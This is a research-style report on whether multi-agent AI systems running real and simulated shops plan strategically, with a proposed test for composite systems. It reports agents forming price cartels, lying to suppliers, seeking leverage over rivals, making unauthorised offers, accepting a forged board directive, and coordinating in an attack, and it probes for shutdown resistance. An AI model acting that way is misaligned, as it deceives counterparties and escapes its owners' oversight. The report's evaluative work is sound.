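Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a larger arrangement. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It was given customer-tracking software, a stock system that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering anything. A second agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. A third, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive. It set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, received its reports, and ruled on its requests to be lenient with customers.

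Cash had the coordinator's job, but the model it worked with seems to have been quite thin. One of its messages set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, prohibited any margin under 50% and ended with "Build the empire." Apart from the slogan, this is a project model, with targets and limits but nothing about what the money would be for. The message also understated the amount still to earn by about $64, based on its own figures.

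After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. Cash refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost the shop more than discounts, so counting only discounts would overstate the improvement. For example, a 20% discount on a $10 item gives up $2, while refunding a customer who keeps the item gives up $10, as much as five discounts.

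Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, Cash. It attributes many of Cash's weaknesses to running on the same model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, so that Cash tended to miss the same things Claudius did. The two also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic gives much more credit to procedures. Its staff began making Claudius check the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer's request for it. The quoted prices rose and the promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic also thinks Clothius helped, because a clear division of jobs let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. By the end, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

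A checklist and a separate merchandise agent apparently helped more than a manager did, which seems to favor narrow components. But Anthropic didn't test the changes one at a time, and the models and tools also improved while customers got bored with asking for discounts. The procedures probably explain a good part of the improvement, though nobody can say how much.

People also kept making the larger decisions. Staff opened new machines in New York and London because colleagues there wanted them, before the business could reliably profit from its most popular products. Claudius couldn't make payments itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. The shop apparently paid no rent and sold to people who worked nearby.

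### What the procedures didn't cover

Some of the remaining problems fell outside the list of products and prices. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with one side paying the other any difference from the January price. Another employee then told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. The agents had considered suppliers and quantities, but not whether the deal was legal.

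In another case Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge. It had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum. A model that covered permission to operate might have caught both mistakes. A rule that sends every new kind of contract to a lawyer might also have caught them, and the designer could write that rule without knowing anything about onion contracts.

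Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* attacked the company's structure when a version of the system ran in their newsroom. According to an extract from the newspaper posted on Hacker News, someone gave Claudius an official-looking document saying the board had suspended Cash's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed it on, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted it and everything became free. Cash had authority over prices but poorly understood where that authority came from and who might want to take it away. Carlsmith's strategically aware planner would understand this well, which would also make it harder for its owners to remove. A builder who only wants to stop forgeries can instead require the board's instructions to arrive through a channel that customers can't use.

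Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines run by AI agents at technology companies, apparently including Anthropic's, with total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in. In a "happy hour" promotion, one agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After calculating that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue, it asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders. When another customer claimed to want new language-processing algorithms, an agent drafted a letter asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license some. At a customer's request, the agent had made a decision about what the business should become. A human reviewer stopped the letter.

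Andon Labs also looked for power-seeking. Its agents tried to expand into new markets and win more customers, as a business would, but went no further. None refused maintenance or shutdown. Two agents worked under a chief executive for months, and neither tried to overrule or get around it. The chief executive wrote about its "empire" but did not act on the idea.

### A simulated year of trading

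Andon Labs had started with a simulation, Vending-Bench, which gives an agent a vending machine, an email account and a search tool and leaves it to run the business. In the original version, according to a summary by Steel.dev, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. These failures didn't coincide with the agent's working memory filling up, which suggests the cause was faulty reasoning more than a lack of memory.

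Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the harder second version of the benchmark, which adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

In *Vending-Bench*, a mid-2026 talk, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. His chart stopped at $10,000, about a sixth of the human estimate. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, did worse than Opus 4.7. To explain Opus 4.8's result, Petersson pointed to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, running even a simulated vending machine draws on a skill that general ability doesn't fully supply.

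In a version called Arena, several agents each run a machine, compete, and can email one another. Nobody asked them to behave strategically, but they formed price cartels, lied to suppliers about rival quotes, and threatened price wars against competitors who broke price agreements. Petersson quotes Fable 5 describing a chance to profit by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

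In August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reported that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It also tried to become the others' wholesaler.

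This is the best evidence so far that an agent with an open-ended commercial goal will plan with a strategic model. Fable 5's reasoning treats influence over a competitor as worth acquiring, which none of the reports on software and research agents showed. The difference is probably that the Arena agents had rivals. In the pricing example, head office could ignore other firms until one of them responded to its prices, but the Arena agents had to deal with rivals' responses from the start.

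The evidence is weaker on whether a strategic model was necessary. Opus 5 earned the most and broke the most agreements, but with only three models to compare, its balance might equally reflect better buying. Andon Labs could test this by giving the same model a fixed pricing rule and no contact with its rivals, then measuring how much less it earned. The agents might also behave differently with real people. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer's refund because the customer was simulated, and agents would have less reason for scruples about competitors if they were simulated too.

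### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs had already moved to real premises, signing a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and let it "do whatever it wanted" with the space, in the company's words, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It chose to open a boutique selling books, candles, games and art prints, picked the stock, set the prices, designed the interior and hired two people.

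SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that the people behind the shop signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes had trouble with. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff and guarantees their pay. Luna interviewed the two employees without telling them at the outset that an AI would be their only boss, and failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend in April.

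By 22 June the shop had made 512 sales worth $17,194, or about seven sales a day averaging $34 each. Using the models had cost $15,744, almost as much as customers had spent, and the bank balance was down to $66,612. Even if half of each sale were profit, the shop would need about 15 sales a day to pay the rent, before any wages.

A store run by an AI agent called Luna was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the store, and had answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* relayed a report from the news site SFGate. The report's headline described no customers and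 rapid losses.

Better staff scheduling wouldn't have closed the gap. Luna hadn't chosen the shop's largest cost, and the biggest decision it did make was what kind of shop to run. To decide that, it needed some idea of who lived nearby, what other shops offered them, and how long the money would last. Luna did make the decision, but the sales suggest that it chose badly. A person given the same street and rent might also have failed, and there is no comparison shop.

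### A café in Stockholm

The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona was told to run a profitable café and work out the details itself, so it had less choice than Luna about what the business would be. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona started competently, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff, opening accounts with bakeries and securing a permit for outdoor seating. Fortune (2026) described a "lead agent" that interviewed baristas by phone and made them offers, so the company evidently used more than one agent.

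Day-to-day buying went badly. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days forgot the bread. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, drawing on Andon Labs' own post, that Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited working memory, since Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. A stock ledger would have helped, as the one in Project Vend's second phase presumably did.

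In about two months, Mona spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000 from customers. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and the results improved modestly. Petersson warns against comparing the two models, because newspaper coverage was bringing in unusual customers while Gemini ran the café. Even so, in November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded its sales.

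When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that there were no sales outside them, but there couldn't have been any because the café was closed. A coordinator that only reads its own records will tend to conclude that its present plan is right. It has to think of alternatives and try them, which a new business needs to do all the time. But the alternatives could come from a rule, such as opening two hours later for one week each season, so the mistake doesn't show that Mona needed to understand power.

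### Who decided what

The trials differ a good deal in how much they left to the agents:

| Trial | What rules settled | What agents decided | What people did | What the business faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Bankruptcy below $0 | One agent chose stock and prices | Restocked the fridge and acted as wholesaler | A free staff fridge |
| Project Vend, second phase | Price and delivery checks | A shopkeeper, a merchandise agent and a chief executive shared the work | Approved purchases, opened new sites, blocked an illegal deal | Contract and wage law, hostile customers |
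| Vending-Bench Arena | The simulation's rules | One agent ran each machine | Nothing during a run | Rivals able to bargain and retaliate |
| San Francisco shop | A spending limit | Luna chose the concept, stock, prices and staff | Signed the lease, employed the staff, helped with permits | Rent, permits and a choice of what to become |
| Stockholm café | A starting budget | Mona chose suppliers, menu and staff | Decided that it would be a café and changed the model | Permits and competing cafés |

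Only the second phase of Project Vend offers much evidence about dividing a business among components, and in it the agent with the broadest role contributed least. The success of that phase supports the modest form of the reply to Carlsmith. It does not support the ambitious form as well, because people chose the sites and the customers and could stop a bad contract.

The radio stations come closest to testing the value of saving money for unspecified purposes. Petersson found that one station, which sold a $250 advertising slot, spent its income almost as soon as it arrived, often on new songs. He wanted longer-term investments but saw little sign of them. An agent planning with a strategic model would have had some reason to save, but this one apparently treated its balance as money to spend.

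Similarly, GPT-5.5 refused to give a free item to someone who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers. Petersson thought the exchange might have been worth it. Deciding would have required estimating the value of that person's influence, though nobody knows whether the promotion would have brought in any customers.

Most of the other losses came from forgetting orders and giving in to customers. They provide little evidence for or against strategic models, because a business that buys eggs it can't cook will fail before its understanding of its rivals matters. So the first phase of Project Vend is weak evidence that running a shop takes strategic awareness, and the failures in Stockholm are weak evidence that agents lack it.

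The owners' tolerance for losses also distorts the results. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs was testing what Luna could handle rather than seeking retail profits, and planned to keep the shop open for the full three years. Rent for that period comes to $270,000, so the owners must have expected the shop either to do exceptionally well or to need more money. An ordinary owner would have closed it or changed the concept. Luna therefore had little to gain by protecting its budget, its permits or its own position, and its failure to protect them is weak evidence of what an agent would do if its survival depended on sales.

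Every agent in these trials, including the merchandise agent, ran on a general language model. None of the trials used a coordinator limited to a project model, so they don't show how one would perform. Claudius with its checklists came closest, and its business was selling snacks and stress balls to its maker's employees.

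## Testing whether the whole system is strategically aware

Three agents, a set of procedures and several people set the prices at Project Vend together. Separate tests of each agent could find that none of them planned strategically without showing whether the shop as a whole did. The same problem applies to any claim that narrow components are running a business, because Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness can fit a composite system even if it fits none of its components.

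### A chief executive made from four systems

Carlsmith gives a toy example. A company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning, and builds four systems to do it:

- One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
- One generates plans that the earnings predictor scores highly.
- One predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
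- One breaks the chosen plan into subtasks and assigns them to further systems.

Together, the four systems are trying to raise earnings in a way the judges would accept, though none of them need be trying to do so on its own. Suppose the generator produces three plans. The predictor estimates that opening a second shop would earn £200,000, signing a five-year contract with the main supplier £300,000, and secretly buying that supplier £400,000. The panel would probably reject only the secret purchase, so the company signs the contract. The predictor rates the contract highly because it has learned from the records of many businesses that a secure supply protects a firm from its rivals. This knowledge about power determines what the company does, even though the predictor produces only numbers.

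Carlsmith stresses that someone designed the combination of systems in his example to plan. He separately lists the possibility that modular systems could interact in complex ways and begin to behave like an agent without anyone designing them to. He also points out that people could do some of the subtasks, and that real judges could replace the system that predicts their opinion. But if a person's work doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI system does it.

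Drexler objects to a more general assumption, which he says is common in discussions of AI safety, that any system of rational agents acts as a single agent. He considers the case for it extraordinarily weak. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences, and agents that each choose rationally can produce a poor result overall, as the firm's two departments did when each set its price to maximise its own profit. Services can also compete for a task or criticise one another's proposals. A client can choose which of two competing agents to ask, and a model that treats them all as one entity leaves out that choice.

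These points show that a collection of services need not be an agent, but they don't rule it out. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into something that behaves like a single general agent. He also considers unintended agent-like behaviour a real concern, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ones. He sees no clear boundary between agents and non-agents, and recommends studying how to design stable services and which systems might start to behave like agents.

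Drexler shows why checking whether a system's choices are consistent, as a rational agent's should be, is a weak test of strategic awareness. A system that never acts, or acts only once, can't be inconsistent, so it passes.

### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Their best-known illustration is a court in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke its terms.

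| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each ground for liability and a majority rejects liability. If the court votes on the outcome, the defendant wins. If it votes on each ground and draws the conclusion, the defendant loses, although only Judge A thinks the defendant is liable. The court's decision therefore depends on its procedure as well as on the judges' votes on the two grounds.

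A group can even adopt a view that every member rejects. Suppose liability requires three conditions, and each of three judges accepts two of them but doubts a different one. All three judges would say the defendant isn't liable. But each condition would pass by two votes to one, so a court that voted on the conditions would find the defendant liable.

List and Pettit had earlier proved that when questions are logically connected like these, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, give each member equal weight, settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements. To stay consistent, a group must therefore let some of its judgements differ from its members' views on those questions. In 2021 List compared such groups with AI systems, since both are non-human agents that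 pursue goals.

The same thing could happen in an AI system that combines votes. Three components might assess whether a retailer should buy its supplier, which makes sense only if a shortage is likely and the retailer could run the supplier at a profit. If they split as the judges did and a fixed rule combines their answers on the two conditions, the retailer buys. Someone who had asked each component about the purchase itself would have found two of the three opposed and expected the system not to buy.

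The court's "view" may be only shorthand for three judges and a rule, but pointing this out doesn't help anyone predict the verdict, and Carlsmith requires only that a description be accurate enough for prediction. A more serious limitation is that the court reaches a verdict but doesn't make a plan. The example shows that a composite system can hold judgements its components lack, but not that these judgements would add up to a model of power or that the system would use one to plan.

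### What a wide range of abilities implies

A system that can reach many different goals probably contains a good deal of information about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They define an agent as anything that takes a goal and the history so far and produces an action, however it does so. Fifty narrow components, a shared file and a rulebook count as one agent if together they turn a goal into the company's next action, so the theorem still applies when the work is divided.

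The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent always takes the same action in the same circumstances.
- For every goal with up to n steps, including goals that offer a choice of routes, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

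Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose someone wants to find out how punctual a purchasing system takes a supplier to be. They give it a goal that it can reach either by pressing a green button and then placing 100 orders of which at most 69 arrive on time, or by pressing a blue button and then placing 100 orders of which more than 69 do. If the supplier is punctual 70% of the time, blue is the better choice, with a 55% chance of success. Raising the threshold from 69 to 70 makes green better, with a 54% chance. A system that switches buttons at this point is treating the supplier as about 70% punctual, even if no component ever recorded that number.

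The next table shows the largest possible error, in percentage points, for an agent with a failure rate of 10%:

| Steps in the longest goals | An event with a 50% chance | An event with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have a model if its goals are long enough. If it succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of 1,001 steps, its behavior would still reveal the 50% probability to within about seven percentage points. But with goals of 101 steps, an agent could ignore a rare event, acting as though something with a 1% chance never happened, and still meet the standard.

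Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment, and its average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method uses only behaviour, so an outsider could in principle apply it to a company even if barred from inspecting the models its components run on.

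Language models often give different answers to the same question, which breaks the assumption that an agent always acts the same way. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully see. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. In the two-button example, a system that tossed a coin would succeed half the time whatever the supplier was like, so allowing a failure rate of one half would admit a system with no information about the supplier.

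Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for agents that only pursue goals their very next action has to achieve. Such an agent can be the best possible at all these goals while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities in its environment. A component with a one-step job may therefore need no model. But a company that reaches distant goals by linking many one-step jobs isn't short-sighted in this sense, so the exception may cover every component without covering the company.

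### How much of the theorem carries over to power

This result counts against the claim that no part of a system needs a strategic picture, but it is easy to overinterpret.

The model that can be recovered from an agent covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. If a system can reach any goal involving warehouse stock, the theorem implies that it has a model of the warehouse. To recover a model of power, the system would need similar abilities with lenders, rivals and regulators. Most companies pursue one goal, profit. An owner who watches a company make money learns far less about the company's model than someone who can give it hundreds of different goals.

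The assumptions also leave out much of what matters about power. If every state can be reached from every other, the environment can't include an irreversible bankruptcy or shutdown. If probabilities never change, rivals can't learn. According to the table, an agent could also do well at long goals while ignoring a 1% chance of closure.

Even if a model of power can be recovered from a system's behaviour, the system may not plan with it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for planning. For example, a designer with a strategic model could write a rulebook that responded well to hundreds of goals. An outsider could recover part of the designer's model from the responses, even though the rulebook was a fixed procedure. Carlsmith's definition concerns whether the system plans with the model, so a test should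 examine how the system reacts to something new.

### Changing how the world responds

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently, and base a test for agency on this definition. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

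Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the opposite way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left. It would also go left if the ice became so slippery that it slid the wrong way 75% of the time.

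Kenton and colleagues also test whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake. They imagine making the mouse's chance of eating the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice but still cares about cheese, which shows that position was only a means. The same reasoning applies to money and influence. If a company stops trying to gain influence over a supplier once that influence can no longer affect its profits, it was treating the influence as a means, as a strategic planner would.

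The answer can depend on where someone draws the system's boundary. If an engineer rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program usually can't adapt once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different environment. The same applies to a retailer run by a fixed page of rules that its owner rewrites every year.

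The formal version of the test changes one variable at a time, holds all the others fixed, and records what responds. With ten yes-or-no variables, a complete set would take 5,120 experiments, because each variable has to be observed under all 512 settings of the other nine. The guarantee that the method finds the right agents assumes that every agent makes the best possible choice, never switches between equally good options without a reason, and has a way to learn about each change. AI components built from language models break at least the first two assumptions.

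*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a deeper objection. The method separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from variables that describe how the ordinary ones behave, such as the slipperiness of the ice. Kenton and colleagues don't define which variables belong in the second group, and the same situation can be described with or without them, so their method can find an agent in one version and none in the other. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical. These are good reasons not to treat the test as a yes-or-no detector. A builder can still use its basic idea by changing what an action would achieve and seeing whether the plan changes.

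This idea is also too broad to identify strategic awareness. A pricing program that responds to demand passes the test, and so would the program that schedules a school's construction if it learned that the roofers worked faster than expected. Testing for strategic awareness requires changing facts about power in particular.

### Measuring whether agents act together

When the parts of a system act together, it may be possible to measure this from their behaviour. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of ten AI agents on a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent reacts to "too low" in the same way, the total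 overshoots and then swings back, so the group does better if its members react differently.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly but not separately. For example, suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch tells someone nothing about the light, but knowing both settles it. One of Riedl's measures of synergy for the whole group is

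(what the group's total error now predicts about its next total error) − (the sum of what each agent's guess alone predicts about it).

A positive result means that the whole predicts its own future better than the separate parts do. Suppose the group's error carries 0.6 bits of information about the next error. If each of the ten agents carries 0.02 bits, the result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. But the measure can miss real synergy, because it counts information that the agents share once for each agent. If all ten carry the same 0.1 bits, the result is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, even if the agents are also coordinating in a way that no single guess reveals.

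Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave agents only the rules, the second added a personality, and the third also told them to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy was above zero on average in all three. The guesses of any three agents reliably helped to predict where the group was heading only when agents were told to think about others, and the agents in those groups also settled into the most distinct roles. The instruction didn't significantly raise the share of groups that won. Neither synergy nor overlap between agents predicted success alone, but groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the study as a way to check the common claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

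The measure wouldn't help much with a single company. Only about 3.5% of the groups showed significant synergy individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. The result is convincing only when evidence from hundreds of groups is combined. Riedl also used one simple game and mostly measured synergy between pairs. He warns that such patterns arise in very simple systems and don't imply sophisticated thought, so measured coordination doesn't show that a group has a model of power.

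It does show that separate agents can come to act together without exchanging messages. Agents that do exchange messages can coordinate more extensively. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of agents meant to work separately had pooled messages and joined in a single attack. A builder who relies on keeping components separate should check that they stay separate while the system runs.

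### A test for a composite system

Each of these works supplies part of a test, but none tests a whole company for strategic awareness. The procedure below combines their ideas. It is new to this report, and nobody has tried it on a working business.

1. Draw the boundary around everything that shapes the company's actions. This includes stored records, written rules and the people who approve plans, as well as the AI components. If someone regularly rewrites the rules or the components' instructions, include that person too, as with the thermostat and its designers.

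2. Put Carlsmith's two questions, about having more computing power (or money) and about resisting shutdown, to the whole system. The questions should go through the channel that normally produces plans, so that the answer draws on every record and component the system would use in its work. Good answers show only that a strategic model is available somewhere.

3. Change one fact about money, influence or permission and compare the plans. The fact has to arrive the way such news normally would, because a system can't respond to something it never learned. Run the system many times without the change as well, since language models vary from run to run. Include a fact that no rule or record anticipates, because a fixed rule can respond correctly to the situations its designer foresaw.

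4. Where a plan shifts, change what the extra money or influence could achieve and run the system again. If it still goes after the influence when the influence has become useless, it probably wanted the deal for some other reason.

5. Replace the parts one at a time to find where the response is lost. The replacement should do the ordinary job without the knowledge in question, such as a blank file for a record or a simple rule for a planner. Replacing one general language model with another won't help, because both know roughly the same things about business. If removing any single part makes no difference, two parts may hold the same knowledge, so the tester should remove them in pairs. A system with eight parts has 28 pairs.

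Testers should do all this in a copy of the company with simulated customers, suppliers and bank accounts, because a false message about a loan could lead a real business to do something expensive.

Almost any company is strategically aware if its owner counts as part of it, because the owner is strategically aware. A more useful test is to replace the owner with automatic approval and see whether the company behaves differently. If it doesn't, the owner is in the position Carlsmith described, of someone whose part in the work doesn't constrain the outcome.

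### Applying the test to an invented company

Thornbury Tools sells garden equipment online. A forecaster predicts sales, a planner writes a monthly plan, a legal checker predicts whether a lawyer would approve it, and an assigner turns the plan into subtasks. All four are general language models with short briefs. The company keeps a log of past decisions, and its owner approves any plan that costs more than £10,000. The firm that built the system says that none of its components needs a strategic picture.

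The tester first asks what would happen if the company had twice as much cash. The system replies that it could order stock before the spring, when suppliers raise their prices, and survive a bad summer. The tester then asks what would happen if the system tried to stop the owner from closing it. The system replies that the owner controls the bank account and would probably close it anyway. The answers are sensible, so a strategic model is available.

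The tester then gives the system two pieces of news, in separate runs. In one, the bank says it will end the company's overdraft in six months. In the other, a manufacturer offers an exclusive contract that costs slightly more than the present arrangement, and the company's main rival depends on that manufacturer. Without the news, two plans in 20 set aside extra cash, and one in 20 signs an exclusive contract with anyone. The table shows the invented results of 20 runs with each piece of news:

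| Part replaced | Set aside more cash after the bank's message | Signed the exclusive contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 14 |
| Forecaster, by last year's sales figures | 16 | 12 |
| Legal checker, by one that approves everything | 17 | 14 |
| Decision log, by a blank file | 3 | 13 |
| Planner, by a rule that repeats last month's plan | 0 | 0 |
| Owner, by automatic approval | 17 | 19 |

With no parts replaced, both responses are far too large to be chance. The response to the bank's message depends on both the planner and the log. The tester finds a log entry from three years earlier in which the owner wrote that a bank had once withdrawn credit at short notice, and that the company should always keep enough cash to cover six months of costs if this looked likely to happen again. The planner was therefore applying a person's rule. Replacing the rule with a blank file removes the response,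 so there is little sign that the planner would have worked out the need for cash itself.

The contract is different, because the company still signs it without the log and no rule mentions rivals. To find out why, the tester repeats the experiment but adds that the rival has a second manufacturer and would lose nothing. If the company now signs in only two runs out of 20, it had been paying extra because the contract would hurt the rival, an effect it had worked out from general knowledge. That is planning with a strategic model, at least about competitors. If it still signs in 13 runs, it probably valued a reliable supply.

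The builder's claim about the components might still be accurate in the sense that each brief describes a narrow job and the planner's never mentions competitors. But a general model in the planner's position used what it already knew, and the system as a whole acted on it. The owner mattered, because the contract went through five more times when nobody had to approve it. The legal checker made no difference to this decision because an exclusive contract of this kind was legal.

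Finally, the tester tells the system that the owner will replace the planner next quarter. In 20 runs, no plan includes steps to delay this or to sign contracts that only the current planner could manage. This suggests that the company doesn't plan for its own continuation, but 20 runs can't establish it. A system that resisted replacement one time in seven would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 runs. A tester who is most worried about rare behaviour needs hundreds of runs and has to decide in advance what to look for.

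The simulation may also affect the results, as it may have done with the vending-machine agents. Thornbury's planner might sign an aggressive contract because it infers that the rival isn't real, or behave unusually well because it detects signs of a test. The tester can make the copy more realistic and compare its plans with those the company made before testing began. A month of runs also can't show what happens when the builder revises the planner's instructions after a poor year. If the revision rewards whatever made the most money, the company may become more strategic over time without any of its components changing.
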